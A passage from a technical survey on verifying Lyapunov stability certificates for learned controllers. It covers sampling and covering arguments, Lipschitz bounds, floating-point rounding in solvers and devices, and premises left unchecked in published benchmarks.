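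Bobiti and Lazar (2016) developed a method of this adaptive kind in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*. Each sample represents a box with its own size and constant, and the required margin includes an extra term for any jump in the dynamics at that point.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines a covering grid with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error band to each prediction. At each grid point, the highest value of V that the band allows for the next state must be lower than the current value by more than a Lipschitz constant times the grid's covering radius. The sublevel set is then a region of attraction with a probability that the user chooses. This is the probability that the bands contain the true dynamics, and if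 they do, the result holds for every state in the set.

Their condition cannot hold at a grid point very close to the origin, because V there is smaller than the required drop and cannot become negative. They assume from the start that some controller stabilises a small set around the origin, and this assumption has to cover the region where the condition fails. In 2018, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause used a neural network for V, trained to capture as much of the region of attraction as possible. Boffi, Tu and colleagues remark in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) that this method gives no formal guarantee for new trajectories.

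### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The largest slope between pairs of samples is a lower bound on L, and the proof needs an upper bound. Suppose the rate of change along a line is

R(x) = −0.1 + 0.2 sin²(100πx),

and the samples are 0.01 apart, starting at zero. Every sample returns −0.1, so the estimated L is zero and the check passes with room to spare. Halfway between samples R is +0.1. The true L is about 63, which would require a margin of 0.31 at each sample.

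Multiplying by a safety factor does not fix this, since any multiple of zero is zero. Sampling more densely makes such a coincidence less likely, but the test does not become a proof.

If the user has formulas for f and V, interval arithmetic or bound propagation gives a true upper bound on L. If f is a physical machine, L is an assumption about that machine, and the certificate should state it. Published methods for estimating L from data replace this assumption with other assumptions about the function.

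### Samples of unknown dynamics

Samples can also bound the error of a learned model and leave the decrease condition to a solver. Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, train a network φ to predict the velocity from the state and the input, and then train V and the controller on φ. Their argument uses these quantities:

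- α, the largest error of φ at any sample;
- h, the largest distance from any state and input to the nearest sample;
- K_f and K_φ, Lipschitz constants of f and φ;
- M, an upper bound on ‖∇V‖.

The error of φ is at most α + (K_f + K_φ)h everywhere. If M times this bound is less than some β, and dReal proves that ∇V·φ < −β outside a ball, then ∇V·f < 0 outside that ball.

For the Van der Pol oscillator, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples on a square of side 3. With α = 0.0085, K_f = 3.46, K_φ = 5.20, h = 0.0005 and M = 1.249, the error term is 0.016, below their β of 0.02.

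The arrangement of the samples matters as much as their number. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) reports that the samples formed an even grid of 3,000 by 3,000. The centre of each cell is then 0.0007 from the nearest sample, slightly more than the stated h, but the error term rises only to 0.018 and the proof still holds. Zhou and colleagues, however, write that their method draws training data "uniformly and independently". If that meant random points, gaps of radius 0.002 would almost certainly remain, the error term would exceed 0.03, and the proof would fail.

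The other two examples in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* are harder to accept. Both have a control input, so the samples must cover inputs as well as states. The value of h is 10⁻⁴ for a unicycle following a path and, according to the appendix, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for an inverted pendulum. Grids that fine would need about 2.5 trillion points for the unicycle and 2,000 trillion for the pendulum. The paper gives no sample count for either system, so the covering step remains unproved until someone justifies these values of h.

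Two further assumptions affect how useful the method is for a system whose equations are unknown. Zhou and colleagues assume that K_f is known, and in their experiments they can compute it from the true equations. They also assume, without checking, that a quadratic local certificate covers the excluded ball. The size of this ball is unclear for the oscillator, because the theorem uses a radius of 0.2 but the solver query as printed excludes every state with ‖x‖² < 0.2, a ball of radius about 0.45.

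Hsieh and colleagues need far fewer samples because they do without the model. If a sample x̄ has measured velocity ȳ, and L is now a Lipschitz constant for f, then at any state x

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·ȳ + ‖∇V(x)‖ L ‖x − x̄‖.

The method joins the samples into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions. For each one, dReal checks that at every state inside, at least one corner gives a negative bound. If the check fails, the program adds a sample at the state dReal returns and redraws the triangles around it. The factor ‖∇V(x)‖ shrinks towards the equilibrium, so the triangles only have to shrink in proportion to their distance from it.

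For the Van der Pol oscillator, 488 samples and 954 triangles were enough to check all states at distances between 0.2 and 1.2 from the origin, and the check took less than two seconds. Hsieh and colleagues call their error bounds "non-statistical", which is correct as long as L is a true upper bound.

The method works poorly when L is large. For the inverted pendulum with the neural controller from Zhou and colleagues, L is 12,752 because the controller reacts very sharply. The program stopped after 78,182 samples without a proof, although dReal confirmed the same candidate when given the true equations. For one three-dimensional polynomial system on a ball of radius 1, the program used all 500,000 samples allowed.

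*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (October 2026) also combines an estimated decrease with error bounds. Its theorem applies to systems whose state is a probability distribution, and certifies a controller and its V "through its decrease and error bounds". This is a proof of the covering kind if the error bounds hold at every state of the region, but the guarantee can only be statistical if they come from errors measured on held-out data.

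### Bounding the share of violating states

If violating states make up a share p of the region, n independent uniform samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 2,000, this probability is 1% when p = 0.23%, so 2,000 samples without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that violations fill less than 0.23% of the region. The number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension, which makes the method tempting for large systems.

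A region that holds 0.23% of the states can be wider in higher dimensions. It could be a disc of radius 0.05 in the unit disc, or a ball of radius 0.36 in the six-dimensional unit ball. If that ball surrounds the equilibrium, every trajectory that converges has to enter it, so a tiny share of the states can affect all of these trajectories.

The calculation also requires fixing V before drawing the samples. Training pushes V to satisfy the condition on its own data, so passing on that data is weak evidence about other states. Testing several candidates weakens the result too. If a user tests up to 100 candidates on 2,000 fresh samples each and keeps the first that passes, the bound at 99% confidence rises to 0.46%.

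A bound on the share of bad states can still contribute to a stability proof. The theorem of Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, described earlier, allows small patches where V rises, or falls too slowly, and a bound on their total volume also bounds the volume of each patch. In their example, the shell between radii 0.7 and 1 has an area of 1.6, and the theorem allows patches with an area of up to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. If about 19,000 random samples from the shell all fell outside the bad set, they would show with 99% confidence that no patch exceeds that limit. The theorem's other conditions would still need proof at every state, and the excluded ball would remain.

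### Certificates learned from trajectories

Boffi and colleagues draw n starting states at random, record the whole trajectory from each, and look for a V that satisfies the decrease condition with some margin γ at every moment of every trajectory. They then bound the probability that a new trajectory from a random start violates the condition at any time.

Unlike the simple calculation above, their theorem applies to the trajectories used to train V, because a function with k adjustable parameters has only a limited ability to fit n trajectories by chance. With high probability over the training data, the share of violating trajectories is at most of order k/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system and the network. The theorem is of little use for a network with about as many parameters as training trajectories.

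In their experiments, they estimated the share directly from separate test data. For a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a push, they trained V on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 others. In the median run, the upper bound on the share of violating trajectories was 1.11% at 99% confidence. The robot may still recover on a violating trajectory even though V briefly rises, but V then proves nothing about that trajectory. With a bound of 1.11%, the robot could also fall over from about one start in 90.

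Boffi and colleagues also derive what they call "global stability guarantees" from their probabilities. If a small enough share of starting states lead to violations, V decreases everywhere the trajectories go, except inside a ball around the origin and along trajectories that start very near the region's edge. Shrinking this ball to radius ζ takes a number of trajectories proportional to k/ζ²ⁿ, where n is now the dimension, the same growth as for a uniform covering grid. In six dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the radius therefore needs 10¹² times as many trajectories.

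This result requires incremental stability, which means the distance between any two trajectories stays below a bound that depends on their initial distance and shrinks to zero with it. Since one of those trajectories can be the one that rests at the origin, this assumption already implies that the origin is stable. The theorem therefore measures how good the learned V is for a system the user already knows to be stable.

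## Rounding errors in solvers and in the deployed controller

The proofs described so far are about real numbers, but the programs that carry them out and the deployed controller store only a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each operation to a nearby number they can store. The relative error of each rounding is at most the unit roundoff u, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision (32 bits) and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision (64 bits). Errors this small matter near the equilibrium because the margin there is also small.

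### False proofs and outward rounding

In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ evaluates to 0 instead of 2020. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) use this sum in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* to show how much rounding can lose. The next number above 10²⁰ that the computer can store is 16,384 higher, so adding 2020 changes nothing. A verifier asked to prove that this sum is below 1 would compute 0 and accept the false statement, even if its method is sound in exact arithmetic.

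Outward rounding prevents this. The program keeps two numbers for every result and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value lies between them. The sum then becomes the interval [0, 16,384], which is too wide to prove that the value is below 1. Outward rounding does not recover the lost digits, but the verifier now returns an inconclusive result instead of a wrong proof.

| Tool | Arithmetic | What its proofs need |
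|---|---|---|
| dReal | Intervals, rounded outward | Nothing further, if the interval library is correct |
| PyRAT, in its sound mode | Intervals, rounded outward | The same |
| α,β-CROWN | Single or double precision, rounded to nearest | A proven allowance for rounding, or a recheck |
| Gurobi and similar mixed-integer solvers | Double precision, with tolerances | A bound recomputed safely, or an exact solver |
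| SeDuMi, SDPA, Mosek (semidefinite solvers) | Double precision, with tolerances | A repair that makes the result exact |

dReal takes its interval arithmetic from a library called IBEX, which accounts for rounding. PyRAT is a neural network verifier from the French research agency CEA. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), its sound mode runs only on ordinary processors, and users can switch it off for speed. α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch, usually on a graphics processor, and does not round outward.

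Speed is a strong reason to accept a solver's rounding errors. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN checked neural Lyapunov functions 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. A user who switches from dReal to α,β-CROWN can still get a proof over the real numbers by rechecking the final boxes with an interval-arithmetic program, which may have to split some of them further.

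### How close to the equilibrium the sign can be trusted

Suppose V falls at a rate of d² at distance d from the equilibrium, and the computed rate is wrong by up to u. The computed sign is then unreliable within √u of the equilibrium, where d² < u. This radius is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in single precision and 10⁻⁸ in double precision.

Rounding can make the pendulum's computed potential energy, 1 − cos x₁, exactly zero near the origin, where its true value is about x₁²/2. The computer rounds cos x₁ first, and for any angle smaller than √u, where u is the unit roundoff, the result is exactly 1. A check that the energy is positive would fail there.

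The loss of accuracy comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers of ordinary size. The formula 2 sin²(x₁/2) gives the same energy without that subtraction and stays accurate at far smaller angles. The quadratic V used for the pendulum also avoids the problem, because every term in it shrinks with the state. A neural V usually has the same problem as 1 − cos x₁. It often has the form N(x) − N(0), where N is a network with biases, and near the origin the two terms are nearly equal and of ordinary size.

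If the rounding error is Ku, where u is the unit roundoff, and the margin at distance d from the equilibrium is md², the computed sign of the margin is unreliable within a radius of √(Ku/m). A sum of n products can be wrong by about nu times the sum of their magnitudes. For 100 products whose magnitudes add up to 10, the worst-case error in single precision is 6 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a radius of 0.008 for a margin of d². In double precision the radius is 3 × 10⁻⁷. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof cannot rely on this cancellation.

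If V is made of ReLU units, its margin is proportional to d, so the radius is proportional to u instead of √u. The octagonal V's margin is about 10⁻⁷ at a distance of 10⁻⁶. Double precision easily resolves this, but in single precision it is about the size of one rounding error. A cube as small as the one Hyperlyve leaves out therefore requires double precision.

The local certificates that cover the excluded ball avoid this problem because checking them involves comparing numbers of ordinary size. For example, rounding in the sixteenth digit does not change whether an eigenvalue of −1 is below zero. Excluding a ball of radius somewhat larger than √(Ku/m) and covering it with a local certificate therefore removes the problem.

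The user can also use the verifier to prove that V falls at a rate of at least τ, a margin larger than the rounding error. This is sound only if someone has proved a bound on that error. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing margins by intuition in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), because a network's weights can amplify rounding errors by any factor.

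### Mixed-integer solvers

When the controller, the dynamics and V are all piecewise linear, a mixed-integer program can express the decrease condition. The solver minimises the decrease V(x) − V(F(x)) over the region, and V passes if the minimum is positive. Such programs need a yes-or-no variable β for each ReLU unit. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, give the standard encoding. For a unit with input s between −100 and 100 and output z, it reads

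z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ 100β,  z ≤ s + 100(1 − β).

With β = 0 the output z is 0, and with β = 1 it is s. By default, Gurobi treats a value within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole, so β may be 10⁻⁵ and z may be 0.001 when it should be 0. Gurobi also lets a solution break each constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. These tolerances enlarge the set of behaviours the solver searches for a violation, much as dReal's δ does, so on their own they only cause false alarms.

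A solver can produce a false proof if the lower bounds it uses to discard parts of the search are too high. It computes each bound by solving a linear program, which minimises cᵀx subject to Ax = b and 0 ≤ x ≤ U. The solver returns a vector y and reports bᵀy as a lower bound on the minimum. This bound is correct if every entry of r = c − Aᵀy is at least zero, but the solver accepts entries as low as −10⁻⁶. With 1,000 variables that each range up to 10, the reported bound can be too high by 0.01.

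The repair is simple when every variable has a known range. Every feasible x satisfies

cᵀx = bᵀy + rᵀx ≥ bᵀy + Σ min(0, rⱼ)Uⱼ,

and this holds for any y, however inaccurate. A program that computes the right-hand side with downward rounding therefore gets a true lower bound. Jia and Rinard recommend conservative solvers of this kind, and add that the verifier must compute the program's own coefficients just as carefully.

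Exact solvers are the alternative. Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting*, run the simplex algorithm in floating-point arithmetic, then reconstruct its answer in exact fractions and certify it in exact arithmetic, using more digits where necessary. They prove that for every linear program, there is a precision and tolerance at which the algorithm takes the same steps as in exact arithmetic. The method can also stop early, once exactly checked upper and lower bounds on the optimum differ by at most a chosen δ. It would suit the small linear programs that Hyperlyve solves on its polyhedra. A mixed-integer proof would need exact arithmetic, or safe bounds, in every branch of the search.

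None of this helps at the equilibrium, where the minimum is zero even for a perfect V and the solver may report 10⁻⁷ or −10⁻⁷. The user must either exclude a neighbourhood or accept values slightly below zero. In 2021, Dai and others checked neural Lyapunov functions with mixed-integer programs and added a tolerance to the condition. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, passing the check does not establish whether V decreases or increases within about 0.001 of the equilibrium if the margin is d², or within about 10⁻⁵ for the octagonal V.

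One of Schwan and colleagues' two methods avoids a vanishing margin. It compares the neural controller with a slower one known to be stable, and computes the largest difference between their outputs. If the slower controller tolerates disturbances of that size, the neural one is stable too. This inequality can hold with a positive margin everywhere, including at the equilibrium, so a solver error of 10⁻⁶ is easy to allow for. The result is weaker, however, because a controller designed to withstand persistent disturbances generally guarantees convergence only to a small set.

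### Sum-of-squares proofs

If f and V are polynomials, one can prove that V never increases by writing p = −∇V·f as a sum of squares. The solver looks for a positive semidefinite matrix G, one with no negative eigenvalues, such that p(x) = vᵀGv, where v is a list of monomials. For the system x′ = −x + x² − x³ with V = x²,

p(x) = 2x² − 2x³ + 2x⁴,

and with v = (x, x²) the matrix G has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so p is positive everywhere except at the origin.

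A semidefinite solver returns a matrix with rows something like (1.9999998, −1.0000001) and (−1.0000001, 2.0000003). This matrix is positive definite, but it represents a polynomial slightly different from p, so as it stands it doesn't prove anything about p. Devadze, Magron and Streif (2020), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs for Lyapunov Stability via Sums of Squares Certificates*, note that higher-precision solvers have the same problem, because their answers are also approximate.

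One repair is to bound the error. The difference between p and vᵀGv can be written as vᵀEv, where the largest entry of E has magnitude ε. If G has s rows, adding E changes its eigenvalues by at most sε. So if the smallest eigenvalue of G exceeds sε, then G + E is positive definite and represents p exactly. The example meets this condition, since sε is 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the smallest eigenvalue is about 1. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan validate solver output with a test of this kind. The test can run in floating-point arithmetic if it includes a proven bound on its own rounding error.

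Another repair is to round the entries of G to nearby fractions, adjust them until the identity holds exactly, and check in exact arithmetic that the matrix is still positive definite. In a variant, Devadze and colleagues subtract a small multiple of each squared monomial from p, find an approximate sum of squares for what remains, and use the subtracted squares to absorb the error. If the squares are too small, the program repeats the procedure with more digits. The result is an exact sum of squares with rational coefficients, which they then verify in a proof assistant.

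If v also contains the constant 1, the corresponding diagonal entry of G must be zero because p(0) = 0 at the equilibrium. G then has a zero eigenvalue and no margin to absorb an error. The algorithm that Devadze and colleagues print has this flaw because it requires a positive definite G over all monomials up to a given degree, including the constant. No system with an equilibrium at the origin can satisfy that requirement. The algorithm's first step also subtracts a positive constant from p, which makes p negative at the origin. Both steps can work if the list of monomials leaves out those of too low a degree, meaning degree below k when V is homogeneous of degree 2k.

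### Recorded wrong answers

The clearest evidence that rounding can invalidate a verifier's result comes from Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programs to show that small changes to an image cannot change its label. Working with ordinary trained networks, they dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just accepted it, took the altered copy that came closest to a wrong label, and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, the running network gave a wrong label that MIPVerify had ruled out. The least accurate of the five, a fast GPU convolution method, accounted for 32 of the 82.

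This attack failed against CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, because CROWN's bounds were loose. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original images in one dataset but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard made it give wrong results only with networks they built for the purpose.

They had to search for inputs where the margin almost vanished, but the margin of a Lyapunov condition vanishes at the equilibrium of every system, so no search is needed.

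Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors in the solvers behind MIPVerify to make it give false answers even for the exact network. Their network contains a unit that computes ω − ω + 1 for a huge weight ω. The true result is 1, but a solver that adds the terms in another order gets 0 and misses the inputs that belong to the second class. They tried 8,500 versions with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and all three wrongly reported every time that no such input exists. Because a weight of 10¹⁶ would look suspicious, they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, where typical weights are about 6.5 or 2, and the attack still nearly always worked. Tiny random changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks exist.

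Programming errors also produce false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained 26 networks with 206 counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou each reported proofs of some properties that these counterexamples violate. The first two shared a library that mishandled one type of pooling layer, and its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, although its developers suspect the link to Gurobi.

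*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not measure rounding errors. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance in every constraint, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. A counterexample must now satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output misses the required value by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still scores, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. If a Lyapunov condition has a margin of d² at distance d from the equilibrium, 10⁻⁴ is the entire margin at d = 0.01.

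The attacks and hidden counterexamples all concern classifiers, not Lyapunov certificates. In the closest case, certificates from a tool called SynNLF failed when others rechecked them. That case is discussed below with the other published certificates.

### The controller on the device

Even a correct proof describes the controller as a mathematical function, and the device computes a slightly different one. It may use fewer digits or add numbers in a different order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to the claims of a formally verified certifier, and develops a theory that covers rounding in both the network and the certifier. An attacker can exploit this difference by building a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic and misbehaves only on particular hardware.

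The first check for a stabilising controller is its output at the equilibrium. In exact arithmetic, Yang and colleagues' correction N(x) − N(0) makes this output correct. But if a workstation computes N(0) and the device computes N(x) in half precision (16 bits), the two may differ by about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at x = 0 when their values are near 1. Applied to the pendulum as a torque, this error moves its resting angle by 5 × 10⁻⁴ radians. The device should compute both terms with the same code, so that they cancel exactly.

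Away from the equilibrium, V still decreases despite a small error in the controller. If the pendulum's torque is wrong by at most η, the rate of change of V rises by at most |x₁ + 2x₂|η, which is no more than √5‖x‖η. V therefore still decreases wherever ‖x‖ is larger than about 2.2η, provided the state stays in the region where its margin is close to ‖x‖². The radius within which V may not decrease is proportional to the controller's error, whereas the radius within which the verifier can't determine the sign of V's rate of change is about the square root of the verifier's error. An error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ gives a radius of about 10⁻⁷ if it is in the controller and 2 × 10⁻⁴ if it is in the verifier.

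Motors often cause larger errors than arithmetic. Suppose the pendulum has no friction, its damping torque −x₂ comes from a motor, and the motor can apply only multiples of 0.01. When the angular velocity is below 0.005, the torque rounds to zero and nothing slows the pendulum, so it can swing forever with an amplitude of up to 0.005 radians. The estimate above, with η = 0.005, gives a radius of 0.011 and a final set that extends to 0.018. With this motor, the pendulum is still practically stable for that set, but it is not asymptotically stable.

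If the equilibrium is unstable without control, rounding the input can make it unstable again. For x′ = x + u with u = −2x, V = x² proves exponential stability. If the motor rounds u to the nearest multiple of q, the input is zero whenever |x| < q/4, and the state moves away from the origin until the motor switches on. The state then stays near q/4 or −q/4 as the motor switches on and off, so no Lyapunov function can prove that the origin is stable.

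Jia and Rinard propose rounding the values inside the network to a coarse grid, so that every device computes exactly the same function as the verifier. This removes the mismatch but makes the controller's output change in steps. A controller that returns zero throughout a neighbourhood of an unstable equilibrium cannot stabilise it, though a grid fine enough for the task still allows practical stability.

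A digital controller also reads the state, computes an input and holds it for a period h, while a continuous-time certificate applies to an input that is updated continuously. If the motor supplies the pendulum's damping in this way, each period multiplies the state near the equilibrium by a matrix with trace 2 cos h − sin h and determinant 1 − sin h. Its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 for periods shorter than π/2 (about 1.57) units of time. For somewhat longer periods the pendulum is unstable, even though its continuous-time certificate is the same.

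A stability proof for the sampled loop must show that the Lyapunov function decreases from x to F(x), the state one sampling period later with the input held constant. Many discrete-time models approximate F(x) as x + hf(x), where h is the sampling period. A certificate for such a model applies to the machine only if the approximation error has a proven bound that shrinks fast enough towards the equilibrium to stay within the decrease margin.

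## Premises that are often left unchecked

Even an error-free solver proves only the inequality its user enters. Lyapunov's theorem also has premises about where V has its minimum, which equations describe the system, what set the check covers and how smooth V is, and a successful run can leave any of them unchecked.

### The minimum of V and the equations behind it

The condition V(0) = 0, which Tan and Platzer found missing from the 2020 paper by Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, does not have to hold exactly for a neural V. Subtracting the constant V(0) does not affect how fast V changes along trajectories, so the proof can require a strict minimum at the origin instead. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues apply a sigmoid to their network's output, which makes V(0) always positive. They add that violations near the origin are then unavoidable. The offset alone would not cause them, but training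 also leaves V with a small slope at the origin, which shifts its minimum slightly to one side. If the pendulum's V had an extra slope of 0.001, it would increase along trajectories in a small disc that touches the origin and reaches up to 0.0016 from it. Li and colleagues therefore exclude a sublevel set {V ≤ c₁}, with c₁ just above V(0).

If V strictly decreases at every nonzero state of a closed and bounded sublevel set inside the checked region, there is no need to check separately that V has its minimum at the origin. Every trajectory in the set then converges to the origin while V falls, so V must be lower at the origin than anywhere else in the set.

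A proof also applies only to the equations given to the solver. Tan and Platzer rechecked several functions from the 2020 paper in KeYmaera X. The function printed for the largest, six-dimensional system is not a Lyapunov function for the equations printed with it. It works if the first equation is x₁′ = −x₁³ + 4x₂³ − 6x₃x₄, as in an earlier paper on the same system. This was probably a copying error, but a reader who has only the article cannot tell a misprint from a false proof. Authors should therefore publish the exact formula they sent to the solver.

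### Sets on one side of the equilibrium

The theorem requires its conditions to hold on a set that surrounds the equilibrium. For x′ = −x² and V = x², V is positive and decreases along trajectories at every x > 0, so a check on x ≥ 0 passes. But every trajectory that starts below zero goes to −∞, so the origin is unstable.

The benchmark of 105 problems that Cao and colleagues built for LLM2Cert includes three whose sets do not contain a neighbourhood of the origin, which the stability theorem in the LLM2Cert paper's appendix requires. These problems, Systems 3, 4 and 5, come from a 2021 paper by Abate and others, who used Z3 to verify them only at states within 10 of the origin whose coordinates are all non-negative. The benchmark's restated targets add the origin but keep the restriction to non-negative coordinates, so each set is a quarter of a disc or an eighth of a ball.

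As printed, the target is so weak that a linear function can meet it. System 3 is

x₁′ = −x₁ + 2x₁²x₂,  x₂′ = −x₂.

The function V = x₁ + 201x₂ is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere in the quarter disc. Its rate of change is −x₁ − (201 − 2x₁²)x₂, which is negative there because x₁ is at most 10. But V is negative at states on the other side of the origin, so it cannot prove stability. It does not prove convergence from the quarter disc either. Trajectories converge only if x₁x₂ < 1 at the start, and the one from (7, 7) reaches infinity in about 0.01 units of time.

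The coordinates in systems 3 and 5 at least stay non-negative. In system 4 they do not:

x₁′ = −x₁,  x₂′ = −2x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂² + x₃,  x₃′ = −x₃ − 1.5x₂.

Where x₃ = 0 and x₂ > 0, x₃ falls at the rate 1.5x₂, so it becomes negative. The state rotates in the x₂x₃-plane, so every trajectory that starts in the set with x₂ or x₃ above zero leaves the set within about 1.8 units of time. The linear function V = 11x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ meets the target for this system too.

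After such an exit, a trajectory can diverge, as in the linear system x₁′ = −x₁ − 2x₂, x₂′ = −2x₁ − x₂. The function V = ‖x‖² strictly decreases along trajectories at every nonzero state with non-negative coordinates, but every trajectory that starts in this quarter-plane with x₁ ≠ x₂ leaves it and goes to infinity.

The eigenvalues of the linearisations show that the origins of systems 3, 4 and 5 are asymptotically stable, so the benchmark's statements are true. However, a check on the one-sided set does not prove them. One remedy is to check a full ball around the origin, small enough that a suitable V decreases throughout it. For systems 3 and 5, one could instead claim stability only for non-negative starting states, which is enough when the coordinates are populations or concentrations.

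### Decrease on a box and trajectories that leave it

A Lyapunov function that decreases throughout a box does not by itself support a stability claim about the whole box, as the pendulum that swung over the top showed. Yarbrough and colleagues make such a claim about Hyperlyve's polytopes, and write that the tool typically certifies a much larger volume than tools that report a region of attraction. Whether the claim follows depends on whether trajectories can leave the polytope, which varies among their benchmarks.

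- **Networked epidemic model.** Each coordinate is an infection level between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium is at a corner of the cube. Trajectories cannot leave the cube, so the claim holds for all of it, apart from the tiny excluded neighbourhood.
- **Two-link robot arm.** The box allows each angle and each velocity to vary by ±π/8. If a joint is at its largest angle and still moving outwards, the state leaves the box at once. The same is true of any box of positions and velocities for a mechanical system.
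- **The polynomial system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂.** The smaller of its two domains is the square where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10. On the edge x₁ = 10, x₁ increases wherever x₂ > 1. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it falls.

Every trajectory of the polynomial system converges to the origin, as Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 by other means. But checking a function only on the square cannot prove convergence for trajectories that leave it. Trajectories starting in about 35% of the square do leave, so a function checked this way can certify at most the other 65%.

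Hyperlyve could correct the claim with almost no extra computation. V is affine on each polyhedron, so its minimum on the polytope's boundary occurs at a corner of some polyhedron, and the program already evaluates V at all these corners. Any sublevel set below that value lies inside the polytope. The epidemic model needs an exception for the faces through the equilibrium, which trajectories cannot cross.

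Other methods build the requirement into the check. Yang and colleagues, as described earlier, verify that the next state stays in the box. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues does the same for continuous time with two conditions:

1. V decreases at every state of the box with c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂.
2. At every state on the boundary of the box with V ≤ c₂, the velocity points strictly inwards.

Under these conditions, trajectories that start in the box with V ≤ c₂ stay in it and reach {V ≤ c₁} in finite time. The paper's formula for the first condition omits the level V = c₁, although the explanation below it includes that level. Without that level, a trajectory may never reach {V ≤ c₁}. For x′ = 1 − x, V = x², c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4, V decreases wherever 1 < V ≤ 4, but the trajectory from x = 2 approaches 1 without reaching it.

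For the pendulum, the second condition enlarges the certified region by raising the certified level from just below 5 to just below 6. V is as low as 5 on the boundary of the box, at (2, −1), but the angle is decreasing there, so the state moves inwards. The velocity also points inwards everywhere on the edges x₂ = ±2.5. On the parts of the edges x₁ = ±2 where the velocity does not point inwards, V is lowest at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), where it equals 6.

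Li and colleagues argue that the user still has to choose a good box even when the certified region is allowed to touch it. Their training method therefore simulates trajectories from the current estimate of the region of attraction and enlarges the box to contain the farthest states that convergent trajectories reach.

Staying in a set does not imply convergence. For a six-dimensional quadrotor model, the conditions were verified only for c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.2 + 10⁻⁵, which took 58 hours. This proves that trajectories starting in {V ≤ 0.2} stay there, but not that they approach the equilibrium.

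### Kinks in V

In continuous time, the theorem assumes that V is continuously differentiable. The gradient of a ReLU-based V jumps at the facets, the flat boundaries between its polyhedra. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore replace the usual rate of change with the upper Dini derivative:

D⁺V(x) = lim sup, as δ falls to 0, of [V(x + δf(x)) − V(x)]/δ.

D⁺V measures how fast V changes as the state begins to move with velocity f(x). Inside a polyhedron, it equals ∇V·f. At a facet, the same formula holds with ∇V taken from the polyhedron that the velocity points into. If the velocity runs along the facet, the gradients on both sides give the same value. If D⁺V is negative at every nonzero state of a closed and bounded sublevel set inside the region, trajectories in that set converge to the origin.

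The theorem behind Hyperlyve requires D⁺V < 0 only in the interior of each polyhedron. By continuity, D⁺V is then at most zero on the facets, which is enough for stability but not for convergence. Yarbrough and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that a trajectory that never converges would have to circle along the facets with V constant, and that its path would then have sharp corners, which a smooth f does not allow.

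In two dimensions this argument can be completed on a closed and bounded sublevel set inside the region. LaSalle's theorem is needed to rule out a trajectory that fails to converge while V keeps falling towards a positive limit. By that theorem, each trajectory approaches a set made up of trajectories along which V is constant. Away from the origin, such a trajectory would have to follow line segments forever without stopping or turning, which is impossible in a bounded set.

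In three dimensions a facet is part of a plane, so a smooth closed orbit can fit inside it. Let M be the largest of |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₃|, and let V = M + max(M − 1, 0). A ReLU network can represent this function, whose slope doubles at the surface of the cube M = 1. Consider the system

x′ = −g(x)x + 0.1(−x₂, x₁, 0),  g(x) = (x₁² + x₂² − ¼)² + (x₃ − 1)².

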